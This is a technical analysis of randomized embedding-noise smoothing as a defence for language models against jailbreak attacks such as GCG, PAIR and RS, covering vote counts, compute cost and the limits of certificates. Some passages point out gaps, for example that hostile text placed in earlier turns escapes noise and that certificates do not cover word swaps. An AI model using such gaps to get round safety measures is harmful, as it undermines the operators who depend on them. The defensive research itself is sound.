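*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) describes how Llama-2 models normalise the vectors before every attention layer, using a rule called RMSNorm:

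RMSNorm(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε) ⊙ g.

Here g is a learned list of weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we multiply x by a positive number a, then a appears in both the numerator and the denominator and almost cancels, unless a is so small that ε matters. The first attention layer therefore receives nearly the same input as before. Llama-2 also represents word order by rotating vectors inside the attention layers. A model that instead added a position vector to each embedding would be more sensitive to scaling, because scaling the embedding before the addition would change the relative sizes of the word and position vectors.

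But scaling does have an effect in the next step, when the model adds the attention layer's output to the embedding as it was before normalisation. Each later layer adds its own output to this running sum, known as the residual stream. After the first attention layer, the sum for a scaled token is ae plus an update that does not depend on a. Suppose e has length 1 and the update has length 0.5, at right angles to e. The update then turns the vector by 27° if a is 1, by 9° if a is 3, and by 63° if a is 0.25. Li, Xue and colleagues derive the general relationship and call the slow turning of long vectors "representational inertia". The vector for a token with a large factor therefore stays closer to the direction of its original embedding, while the vector for a token with a small factor consists mostly of information that attention added from the context.

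A negative factor has a more drastic effect, because RMSNorm's output for −x is exactly the negative of its output for x. The attention layer computes the token's query, key and value from this output, so all three change sign. The query and key determine how strongly tokens attend to each other, and the value carries the information a token passes on. Tokens that would have attended strongly to the reversed token now tend to give it little weight, and those that still attend to it receive its information with the sign flipped. The reversed vector does not generally represent a word with the opposite meaning.

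Hard noise reverses an embedding when z₁ is below −‖e‖. This happens with probability Φ(−‖e‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For an embedding of length 1.08, the probability is practically zero at σ = 0.2, about 0.3% at 0.4, 9% at 0.8, 14% at 1.0 and 18% at 1.2. It also depends strongly on the length, falling at σ = 1 from 21% for a length of 0.80 to 8% for 1.38.

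In a prompt of 20 tokens, noise at σ = 1 would reverse 2.8 tokens per copy on average, and only about 5% of copies would have none reversed. The reversed tokens differ from copy to copy, and with ten copies, the chance that a given token is reversed in more than half of them is about 0.1%. Strong hard noise may therefore work somewhat like SmoothLLM, by corrupting a few random places in each copy. This would probably disrupt an attack string found by search, if it needs most of its tokens to act together, more than an ordinary request with some redundancy.

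*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found that in the open model OLMo, embedding length closely tracks how often a token appeared in training, and rare tokens have the shortest embeddings. If Vicuna is similar, hard noise reverses rare tokens more often than common ones. At σ = 1, a token with an embedding of length 0.5 has a 31% probability of being reversed. Disrupting rare tokens more often might help against gibberish strings made of unusual fragments, but it would also damage rare names and technical terms.

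### Which shape worked best against which attack?

In tests on Vicuna-13B, Hase and colleagues found that the best noise shape depended on the attack. Against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a harmful request in fluent prose, hard noise gave the best trade-off between attack success and AlpacaEval win rate. Against RS, which combines a hand-written template with a random search for extra text, soft noise did best, and they chose σ = 1.5.

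For Llama-2-7B, they used orthogonal noise at σ = 0.05 against RS. The model's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so the noise had a length of about 3.2. Every smoothing method they tried, including random changes to 2% of the characters, stopped all the RS prompts on this model, so the result is little evidence of which shape of noise is best.

The differences on Vicuna-13B are also uncertain. The researchers chose the best shape and noise level on the same prompts they used to report the results, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. With only 82 PAIR prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. An operator also has to pick one setting without knowing which attack will come.

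PAIR was harder than GCG to stop without losing quality, whatever the shape of the noise. This is probably because a PAIR prompt persuades through its meaning, so noise that preserves the meaning tends to preserve the persuasion. Noise can break a GCG string and still leave the request next to it readable.

Noise can also disturb the model's safety training. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) report that in six open models, random embedding noise can weaken the refusal while leaving a harmful request understandable. Voting cannot help if this happens in most copies. Hase and colleagues tested only prompts that already contained an attack, so their results do not show whether smoothing makes a model more likely to answer a plainly worded harmful request.

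### Does direction carry the meaning?

In Hase and colleagues' results, hard noise at σ = 0.4 best supports this idea. At that level only about 0.3% of embeddings should be reversed, so nearly all the noise is scaling. It cut PAIR's success considerably with little loss in either quality score, so moderate scaling evidently leaves most of a request intact.

Measurements inside other models also link direction to content. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that in three models, a single typing error turns the affected token's vector by 43° to 56° on average but barely changes its length. To test cause and effect, Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, either turned or scaled vectors in the middle layers of small models, moving them by the same fixed distance each way. In Pythia-410M, with a distance of 1 and typical vector lengths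 of 15 to 25, turning increased the next-token prediction error about 43 times as much as scaling did.

However, scaling did more harm than turning in their test of subject–verb agreement. At a distance of 5, scaling cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning cut it to 87.9%. The main result was also reversed in TinyLlama, where small scalings increased the prediction error about five times as much as turns of the same size. TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, as Llama-2 and Vicuna do, while Pythia uses a different normalisation rule. One small model cannot prove that normalisation explains the difference, and changes in the middle layers may not act like changes to the input. Still, of the models tested, TinyLlama is the most closely related to those that Hase and colleagues used, and its result contradicts their idea.

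The lengths of the noise are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim. If only direction mattered, scaling should have left the attacks intact too, but hard noise broke GCG with the shortest shifts of all. Reversals could explain part of this at high noise levels, but not the effect on PAIR at σ = 0.4. Soft noise also worked best against RS, even though it turns a typical embedding by about 54° at σ = 1.5.

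Orthogonal noise was meant to isolate the effect of direction, but it differs from isotropic noise in only one of 5,120 dimensions. A better test would compare orthogonal noise with hard noise of the same length, keeping every scaling factor positive so that no embedding is reversed.

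## How many noisy copies are needed, and what do they cost to run?

Ten noisy copies can be enough to choose a token when one is clearly ahead, but proving that the choice would stay the same under a useful amount of change to the input takes a hundred or more. Hase and colleagues tested only one setting, with ten copies and 20 smoothed tokens, so the likely effect of other settings has to be estimated from probability theory and measurements on other models.

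### Choosing a token

A finite number of noisy copies can only estimate the output that infinitely many would give, and the estimate improves slowly as copies are added. If a token's probability varies between copies with a standard deviation of s, the average over k independent copies has a standard error of s/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. With s = 0.2, the error is about 0.063 for ten copies and 0.02 for 100.

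A vote follows the same rule, because a token's share of the vote is an average of ones and zeros. Suppose each copy picks the right token with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks the same wrong token. With 10 copies, the right token wins 63% of the time, loses 17% of the time, and ties 20% of the time. With 100 copies, it wins about 97% of the time.

With only two candidates and ties broken at random, ten copies choose correctly 73% of the time, exactly as often as nine. The tenth copy adds computation without improving accuracy, so an odd number of copies is better.

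Close votes need far more copies. To be right 95% of the time, a vote needs about 65 copies if each is right with probability 0.6, about 270 at 0.55 and about 6,800 at 0.51. At 0.9, a vote of ten copies is right 99.8% of the time. Hase and colleagues do not report how close their votes were, so it is unclear how often ten copies were too few.

Extra copies reduce only the random variation in the vote, not the damage that the noise does to most copies. If most copies pick the same wrong token, a larger vote is more likely to settle on it. For example, if each copy picks the right token with probability 0.4, that token wins a majority 17% of the time with ten copies and less than 2% of the time with 100.

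The same arithmetic applies to attacks. The attack that survives in 30% of copies wins an outright majority 4.7% of the time with ten copies, 1.7% with 20 and about 0.1% with 50. But an attack that survives in 60% of copies succeeds more often as copies are added, 63% of the time with ten and 97% with 100.

Robey and colleagues give the corresponding formula for SmoothLLM. If the attack fails in one altered copy with probability a, N copies stop it with probability

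Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The sum starts at half the copies because SmoothLLM treats a tie as safe. If a is 0.9, one copy lets the attack through 10% of the time, two copies 1%, three copies 2.8% and ten copies about 0.015%. Two copies beat three because with two, a single failed attack is enough to stop the answer. This helps to explain their report that one additional query can improve robustness by up to 20 times. RESTA cannot borrow the tie rule directly, because it has no judge to say which of two tied tokens is the safe one.

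A smoothed classifier can decline to answer when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' procedure compares the votes for the top two classes with what a fair coin would produce, and abstains if chance could plausibly explain the lead. The probability that it returns a different class from the one infinitely many copies would choose is at most α. On ImageNet, at a noise level of 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

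Ten copies cannot pass this test at α = 0.001, even if they all agree, because ten flips of a fair coin all land the same way about 0.2% of the time. Eleven unanimous copies would just pass. At the looser α = 0.05, ten copies pass if at least nine agree.

Abstaining also works better for an image label than for a token in the middle of a sentence. If the 12% abstention rate for ImageNet images applied to tokens, about 92% of outputs would be interrupted at least once in their first 20 tokens. The real rate would probably be lower, since many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, but the software would still need a fallback for when it abstained.

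### Proving that the choice is stable

A certificate needs a reliable lower limit on p, the probability that a noisy copy gives the winning answer. The best possible evidence is that all k copies agree. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability pᵏ. Setting pᵏ equal to the permitted error α gives the limit

p ≥ α^(1/k).

A smaller p would have produced a unanimous vote with a probability below α. For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives a certified radius, the largest input change that the proof covers, of σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.001, unanimous copies give these results:

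| Copies | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

At this confidence, at least ten copies are needed to certify anything, because the lower limit on p must exceed one half. Even if all ten agree, the certified radius is practically zero. If one disagrees, the lower limit drops to 0.38 and there is no certificate. When the number of copies is already large, using ten times as many adds only about 0.6σ to the radius. This limit comes purely from sampling, so it would apply even to a classifier that gave the same answer to every input.

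Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, because using the same copies for both would bias the estimate upwards. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while a plain prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

Text needs a certificate for each smoothed token. To keep the total risk of error for 20 tokens at 0.001, an operator could allow 0.00005 for each, which raises the minimum number of unanimous copies from 10 to 15. The copies would also need fresh noise at every token. RESTA keeps its noise fixed, so the text written so far depends on the same random numbers as the next vote, and that vote is not an independent sample.

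### Certifying with fewer samples

Seferis and colleagues worked out how much of the certified radius remains when the number of samples, n, is limited. On average, the radius as a share of what infinitely many samples would give is approximately

1 − 1.64z/√n, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2).

At α = 0.001, z is about 3.29, so the law predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 samples, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000.

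To derive it, they start from the usual normal approximation, in which the lower limit on p falls short of the observed share by z√(p(1 − p)/n). They put this limit into a simple approximation of Φ⁻¹ and keep only the first-order effect of the shortfall. The resulting loss of radius is 0.135h(p)z/√n, where h(p) depends only on p. For p between 0.7 and 1, they treat h(p) as a constant 12.14, which gives the 1.64 (0.135 × 12.14).

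The function h varies more than this suggests. Their formula gives about 19 at p = 0.7, 10 at p = 0.9 and 21 at p = 0.999. The law therefore suits an average over many inputs better than a single input, although they state it for both.

The law rests on two assumptions. One is that nearly all inputs have a p above 0.7, so the winning answer is usually well ahead. Their earlier version for image classifiers, in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024), set the threshold at 0.8 and assumed p was spread evenly above it. The other assumption is that n is at least 30, because the normal approximation is poor for small samples. For ten copies the law predicts a negative radius, which is meaningless, so it can't be used for RESTA's setting.

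Seferis and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much certified accuracy is lost by using n samples instead of unlimited sampling. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with both a correct answer and a radius of at least some required size. Averaged over the possible required sizes, the loss is at most about z/√n, which is 33 percentage points with 100 samples and 10 with 1,000.

They tested both laws on the image-and-text model LLaVA 1.6, pairing each image with a harmful request. They added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image only and had the language model Gemma 2 label each answer as harmful or harmless. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of its size with 1,000 samples and about half its size with 10,000, close to the 56% and 49% that the law predicts. Certified accuracy fell by around 10% and 15% in the same two comparisons, well within the limits.

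One of the four prompts they plotted could not be certified because most of the noisy images produced harmful answers. They point out that a handful of samples can reveal such a case, making thousands more unnecessary. Repeating the experiments at σ = 0.25 and 1.00, with Llama 3.2 and with a different set of images gave similar results. None of the tests added noise to text embeddings, so it is still unknown whether the votes on text tokens are lopsided enough for the law to hold.

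On four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, the run took about 1.6 seconds for any number of samples up to roughly 50, evidently because the copies used capacity that a single request would have left idle. It took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000.

However, Seferis and colleagues note in a footnote that this may not hold in production, where a server runs requests from many users together. The other users' requests would already be using the spare capacity.

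Another way to save samples is to vary their number from one input to the next. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) argues against cutting the number equally for all inputs, because some then lose much more of their radius than others. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) starts with a small sample, which may be enough to certify the required radius or to show that more sampling would be pointless. It draws a much larger sample only for inputs that are still undecided.

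RESTA could use a similar shortcut without changing its output. Six votes out of ten are already a majority, so the server could start with six copies and run the other four only if the six disagree on any of the 20 tokens. The user would then have to wait while the other four read the prompt.

### Counting the computation

Hase and colleagues report no timings, but the amount of computation is easy to count from their method. A token computation here means running the network on one token in one sequence. Without smoothing, a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens take about n + m token computations, assuming the server stores intermediate results so that it never processes the same token twice.

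Prefix smoothing adds k noisy copies of the prompt, each of which also has to process the l smoothed tokens. The clean sequence still has to process the whole prompt and answer, because it writes everything after the opening. The total is

n + m + k(n + l).

With ten noisy copies and 20 smoothed tokens, a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer take 6,200 computations instead of 1,000. Reading the prompt ten more times adds 5,000 of these, and the smoothed tokens add the other 200.

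| Prompt | Answer | No smoothing | Prefix smoothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 550 | 1,250 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 6,200 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 20 | 520 | 5,200 | 10.0 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 5,200 | 55,400 | 10.7 |

In the third row, the whole answer fits within the smoothed opening, so the server never runs the clean sequence. In the last row, the ratio exceeds ten because the server processes the prompt 11 times, once for each noisy copy and once without noise.

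Prefix smoothing adds computation only while generating the first l tokens, as Hase and colleagues say, but generating the first of those tokens requires reading the whole prompt k times. Smoothing all 500 tokens of the answer in the second row would take 10,000 computations, so stopping after 20 tokens saves only 38%. Doubling the smoothed opening to 40 tokens would add 200 computations, while an eleventh copy would add 520. An operator with a limited budget should therefore consider the number of copies first.

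SmoothLLM with ten copies would also take about 10,000 computations for this request, plus those needed for the judge. It would generate ten complete answers, or 5,000 tokens, while RESTA would generate the equivalent of 680 (20 in each of ten copies and 480 in the clean sequence). This difference matters because generating a token usually takes much longer than reading one.

### How much longer does the user wait?

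A model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, but must generate its answer one token at a time. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the speed of arithmetic limits how fast the model reads. During generation, the processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory for each new token, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

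In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that reading time on A100 processors grew roughly in proportion to the number of new tokens. It was about 0.03 milliseconds per token for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.06 for one with 32 billion. Generation is much slower. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the minimum at about 7 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 serving one user.

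At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes at least 3.4 seconds to generate. Reading a 500-token prompt takes about 16 milliseconds, and reading it 11 times takes about 170. On an otherwise idle server, smoothing would therefore increase the total response time by about 5%, even though it requires 6.2 times as many token computations. The user would notice it mainly as a longer pause before the first word.

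The wait before the first token grows with the length of the prompt. For an 8,192-token document, smoothing would increase it from about a quarter of a second to 2.8 seconds. Certification would be far slower. Reading 1,000 copies of a 500-token prompt would take about 16 seconds, and reading 100,000 copies would take about 26 minutes.

A busy server has less spare capacity for extra copies. How To Scale Your Model calculates that on Google's TPU v5e AI chip, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once a step processes about 240 tokens. A single long prompt exceeds that number, while generation reaches it only with about 240 requests running together. Extra copies can therefore share each fetch of the model's weights during generation, but nearly all of RESTA's added work comes from reading prompts, which leaves little arithmetic capacity idle.

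*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models a typical server in a similar way. The server reads prompts one at a time, so reading time depends on the prompt and not on the number of other users. Generating y tokens takes y(d + eB + fBx), where B is the number of sequences running together, x is the length of the context, and d, e and f are constants. RESTA raises B only during the first 20 tokens, but it multiplies the reading time.

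With smoothing, the same hardware could serve less than a third as many users, by a rough calculation. Suppose 64 requests generate together and each step still takes 7 milliseconds. Without smoothing, each request's share of processor time is about 55 milliseconds for generating 500 tokens and 16 for reading the prompt, or 71 in total. With smoothing, generation takes about 75 and reading 170, or about 245 in total. This ignores the time needed to fetch stored intermediate results, which grows with the number of sequences.

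The effect on energy is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues found that each generated token used about 1.7 joules, while lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens barely changed the total energy. This suggests that processing a prompt several times would use little energy. But they sampled the power only every 100 milliseconds, and a 7-billion-parameter model processes 2,048 tokens in about 64 milliseconds, so they may have missed some of the energy used.

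### Memory

The server stores each token's attention key and value vectors so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. For each token, this key–value cache takes 2 × bytes per number × head size × number of key–value heads × number of layers. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a cache size of 6.7 GB for 8,192 tokens, or about 0.8 MB per token, for Llama-2-13B, the model on which Vicuna-13B is based. The model's weights take 26 GB.

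Each noisy copy needs its own cache because the noise changes the keys and values. For a 500-token prompt and a 20-token opening, ten copies take about 4.3 GB. The server can delete these caches after the opening, so it uses this memory only briefly. For an 8,192-token prompt, ten copies would take 67 GB, which together with the weights is more than an 80 GB A100 can hold.

Large caches also slow generation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that because every sequence has its own cache, running more sequences together doesn't remove the memory bottleneck in attention. At an A100's memory speed of about 2,000 GB per second, reading the weights and one 500-token cache takes at least 13 milliseconds per step. Reading ten caches raises that to 15 milliseconds, which adds only about 40 milliseconds over 20 tokens. With 8,192-token prompts, and enough memory to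 hold their caches, going from one cache to ten would raise the time per step from 16 milliseconds to 46.

Many newer models need less memory because several attention heads share the same keys and values. How To Scale Your Model gives an example in which 40 heads share eight sets, making the cache five times smaller. Ten copies of the 500-token prompt would then need less than 1 GB.

### Reusing a shared system prompt

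RESTA adds noise only to the user's message, so the copies are identical up to the first noisy token. Each token in these models attends only to the tokens before it, so the keys and values for that shared text are also the same in every copy, and the server needs to compute and store them only once.

If 400 of the 500 prompt tokens are a system prompt before the user's message, the model has to process only the remaining 100 tokens separately for each of the ten copies. The total falls from 6,200 computations to 2,200. Many servers also keep the cache of a common system prompt between requests. An ordinary request then takes 600 computations and a smoothed one takes 1,800, three times as many. The copies can't share a cache for template text after the user's message, because its keys and values depend on the noisy tokens before it.

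Long conversations require more computation or memory. A chatbot normally keeps the cache of earlier turns and reads only the newest message. If the server adds new noise to all the user's messages at every turn, it has to reread nearly the whole conversation in each copy. With 1,000 tokens of history, a new message of 100 tokens and no system prompt, it would read 11,100 tokens instead of 100. The server could keep the noisy caches between turns, but this would take ten times the memory, and each copy would still have to read the part of the last answer that the server generated from the clean sequence alone.

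Adding noise only to the newest message would cut the reading to 1,100 tokens, because the copies could share the clean history. However, an attacker could then put the hostile text in an earlier message, where later turns would not add noise to it. Hase and colleagues tested only single prompts, so they did not face this trade-off.

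## What can be proved about a smoothed model?

If the noise is isotropic and Gaussian, one can prove that a small enough change to a prompt's embeddings will not change the smoothed model's next token. The proof covers only changes smaller than a tenth of the usual distance between a token and its nearest neighbour. Other guarantees cover whole answers, but they depend on a judge or on assumptions about the attack.

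### The Gaussian certificate

Suppose the model ranks "Sorry" first with probability p when given a noisy copy of a prompt, and an attacker then shifts the prompt's embeddings by a vector δ of length r. The certificate is based on the most that this shift could lower that probability.

Cohen and colleagues do this by finding the base model for which the shift would do the most damage. With Gaussian noise, the shift makes points further along the direction of δ more likely and points further back less likely. The probability of "Sorry" therefore falls most if the base model ranks it first only at the points furthest back. Such a model has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "Sorry" on the near side and another token on the far side. For the original probability to be p, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original input. The shift brings the input closer to the boundary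 by r, so the probability of "Sorry" drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

It stays above one half as long as r is smaller than the certified radius,

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If p is 0.9, for example, a shift of σ leaves "Sorry" with at least 61%, while a shift of 1.5σ could reduce it to 41%. The radius grows slowly as the copies come closer to full agreement:

| p | Certified radius | Radius at σ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
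| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 0.051 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 0.093 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 0.124 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 0.149 |

These values take p as given, whereas a finite number of copies supplies only a lower limit on it.

The proof makes no assumptions about the base model, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also show that a larger radius cannot be proved from p alone, because for any longer shift some base model with the same p would change its answer. A real language model is unlikely to be the worst possible one, so its output may stay the same under larger shifts.

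A second version of the formula helps when no token has a majority, which can happen in text because several acceptable wordings can share the probability. If the top token has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, the radius is (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]. For example, if p₁ is 45% and p₂ is 10%, the radius is 0.58σ.

The certificate shows that the model's output is stable, not that it is safe. An operator sees only the prompt that arrives, and if that prompt already contains a successful attack, certifying it proves only that the attack would also succeed with slightly different embeddings.

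### A limit on how fast probabilities can change

With probability averaging, one can also limit how much any token's probability changes, even when the top token stays the same. Let h(x) be the probability that the base model gives to some token when the embeddings are x, and let ĥ(x) be the mean of h(x + z) over all possible Gaussian noise z. The slope of ĥ in the direction of a unit vector u is

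E[h(x + z)(z · u)] / σ²,

where E is the mean over the noise. Since h lies between 0 and 1, this is largest if h is 1 whenever z · u is positive and 0 otherwise. The product z · u is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, and its positive part has a mean of σ/√(2π). The slope is therefore at most

1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

At σ = 0.04 the limit is about 10, so a shift of 0.01 can change a token's probability by at most 10 percentage points.

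*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves a sharper version. Where the averaged probability is p, the slope is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. This limit peaks at 0.4/σ when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A token with an averaged probability of 99% would still have at least 98.1% after a shift of 0.01. Cohen and colleagues' certified radius follows from this limit and holds for averaged probabilities as well as for votes. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) uses a similar argument for text classifiers, with a slope limit twice as high.

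The limit also applies to a token's share of the vote under majority voting and to the combined probability of any set of tokens, such as all those that would begin a compliant answer. It does not apply to logit averaging, because logits have no fixed range and a tiny shift could change them by any amount.

The limit holds only for the average over all possible noise. If an operator adds the same ten noise vectors every time, the result is the mean of ten unsmoothed predictions, each of which can still change abruptly. If the operator draws ten new vectors at random each time, the limit holds for the average over many runs, but any single run can violate it.

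### Does the certificate cover one changed word?

The radius covers a changed word only if it exceeds the distance between the two token embeddings. Hase and colleagues tested isotropic noise on Vicuna-13B with σ up to 0.04. At σ = 0.04 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.093.

There appears to be no published measurement of these distances in Vicuna-13B, but they can be estimated from other models. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the angles between token embeddings in eight recent models. In each model, at least 94.8% of pairs were nearly at right angles, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. The average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models.

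Two embeddings of length L with cosine similarity c are L√(2 − 2c) apart. With a length of 1.08, the average for a model based on Vicuna, most pairs of tokens would be about 1.5 apart, and nearest neighbours would typically be 1.1 to 1.3 apart. The certified radius is about 8% of the smallest of these distances. These distances would have to be overestimated by a factor of more than ten for the certificate to cover a typical one-word change.

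Closer agreement between the copies cannot, in practice, raise the certified radius to 1.1 at σ = 0.04, because that would require fewer than one copy in 10¹⁶⁰ to disagree. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the certified radius is only about 0.15.

More noise would not help either. Even if p stayed at 0.99, a radius of 1.1 would require a noise level of about 0.47. The noise added to each token would then be about 31 times as long as the token's embedding, and after normalisation the first attention layer would receive the embedding at about 3% of its usual strength. The model probably could not read the prompt, so p would fall below 0.99.

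The radius also limits the total change across the whole prompt. If n tokens each move by a distance D, the prompt moves by D√n, so replacing 20 tokens with unrelated ones moves it by about 6.8. The certificate compares only inputs of the same length, while attacks such as GCG also add text. An operator could reserve empty positions for added text, but each filled position would count as a full token change.

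There are a few exceptions. Jain and colleagues added noise to every token embedding in Llama-2 models and found the nearest token to each result. At most 0.4% of the vocabulary changed to a different token, and some tokens changed even at the lowest noise level. Random noise moves an embedding very little in any one direction, so those tokens must have neighbours much closer than 0.09. The certificate could cover swapping one of them for its neighbour, but such swaps are probably of little use to an attacker.

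Small radii are more useful for images than for text, where the smallest possible change is usually a whole token. Cohen and colleagues point out that within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers at that radius for 37% of images. An attacker who wants an altered image to look unchanged has to make small changes, and the certificate covers many of them.

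Other proofs about language models have the same limitation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves results about a very small language model, BERT-tiny, for changes of up to 0.001 or 0.002 in any coordinate of an embedding. Moving from a token to its nearest neighbour typically requires a change of 0.106 in at least one coordinate. The paper states that its guarantee covers continuous changes, not word substitutions.

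The Gaussian certificate applies to an attacker who alters the embeddings directly, but it covers only small shifts. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to resist shifts of up to 0.05 per token. Shifting four tokens by that much gives a total Euclidean shift of 0.10, which exceeds the certificate's 0.093. An attacker with this kind of access could usually turn smoothing off anyway.

Robustness to small embedding shifts may still be a sign of robustness to text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues compared differently trained versions of a Gemma model and found a correlation of 0.99 between their resistance to embedding shifts and their resistance to GCG. The result comes from training one model against attacks, so it may not apply to smoothing. It also supports only a prediction, because a certificate that covers shifts up to 0.093 can't guarantee robustness to a text edit that moves an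 embedding by 1.1.

### Which shapes of noise allow a proof?

The proof requires the noisy copies before and after a shift to overlap, whatever the direction of the shift. Isotropic noise meets this condition because it spreads in every direction.

Hard directional noise does not meet this requirement, because it moves each embedding only along the line through zero and that embedding. Suppose a two-coordinate embedding is (1, 0), so all its noisy copies lie on the horizontal axis. If an attacker moves it to (1, 0.001), the new copies lie on a slightly tilted line that meets the axis only at zero. A base model could in principle refuse at every point on the axis and comply at every other point on the tilted line. The vote would then go from unanimous refusal to unanimous compliance after a shift of 0.001. A real network is unlikely to behave this way, but a certificate has to rule it out.

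Hard noise allows a certificate only for changes in the embedding's length, with the same formula. At σ = 1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33. The certificate doesn't cover any change in direction, however small, and replacing one token with another nearly always changes the embedding's direction.

Orthogonal noise has the opposite gap because it never moves an embedding along its own line. Even a tiny change in the embedding's length therefore puts all the noisy copies on a different, parallel flat surface. Soft noise usually spreads in every direction, but its shape depends on the embedding. Changing a token changes that shape as well as the centre of the noise, but the proof by Cohen and colleagues requires the shape to stay the same.

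The best settings that Hase and colleagues found all used hard, soft or orthogonal noise. None of these settings has a Gaussian certificate, even for a single token.

### From one token to a whole answer

With greedy decoding, certificates for single tokens can combine into a certificate for a longer text. If a shift is within the radius for the first token, that token stays the same. The vote on the second token then uses the same preceding text, so its certificate also applies, and the same reasoning covers each later token. The radius for the whole text is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it. If 19 tokens have p = 0.999 and one has p = 0.6, the radius at σ = 0.04 is 0.010, compared with 0.124 if all 20 had p = 0.999.

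The argument holds only until the first token that changes. After that, the model continues from different text, so the certificates for later tokens no longer apply. A close vote between "The" and "This" can therefore leave the rest of an answer without a guarantee, even if both versions would have meant the same thing.

With sampling, small risks add up instead. At σ = 0.04, a shift of 0.001 can change the combined probability of any set of next tokens by at most 1 percentage point. If each token has a 1% risk of being affected, the risk that at least one is affected is up to 18% over 20 tokens and more than 99% over 500.

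If every token gets fresh noise, a tighter calculation treats the separate noise vectors for T tokens as one long Gaussian vector. Shifting the prompt by r then shifts this long vector by r√T, so the risk grows roughly with the square root of the length. For a shift of 0.001, this limits the risk to 4.5% over 20 tokens and 22% over 500. That shift is still only about a thousandth of the distance between typical neighbouring tokens.

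Prefix smoothing can certify the opening of an answer, given isotropic noise and enough fresh noisy copies of the prompt, but it guarantees nothing about the text that follows. The base model writes that text from the unaltered prompt, and nothing limits how sharply its output can change, so an arbitrarily small shift in the prompt could change the rest of the answer. Smoothing the whole answer would cover the rest too, but the certified radius would then depend on the closest vote in the entire text.

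### Certifying a judge's verdict

If the model writes a whole answer from one noisy input, the noise is drawn only once, so risks do not add up over tokens. The Gaussian proof applies to any property of the finished answer that has a fixed list of values. Seferis and colleagues use this to certify whether a judge rates most answers harmful or harmless. They point out that the most important case is proving that a model that already refuses a harmful request will continue to refuse.

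They also apply the idea to models that control robots. If a robot has a short list of commands, such as "gripper open" or "base stop", each command is already a class, and the judge only has to correct typing errors. Grouping general answers by meaning is less secure, because the software compares each new answer with those already stored, so the groups can depend on the order the answers arrive in.

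Judges make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues derive a correction. Let p be the true probability that an answer is harmless, q the probability that the judge labels it harmless, and ε the judge's error rate, which they assume is the same for both kinds of answer. The judge labels an answer harmless either correctly or by mistake, so

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

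In practice, q is a lower limit estimated from a sample. If it is 0.90 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, then p is at least 0.944, and the certified radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.59σ. The correction increases the radius because random errors make a large majority look smaller than it is. Seferis and colleagues prove that an operator can safely use q uncorrected if the error rate is unknown but below one half.

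Overestimating the error rate makes the correction unsafe. With q = 0.90 and a true error rate of 1%, p is 0.908, but assuming 5% would give 0.944 and a radius that is too large. Knowing only that the error rate is at most 5% does not justify using 5% in the formula, and it is safer to leave out the correction.

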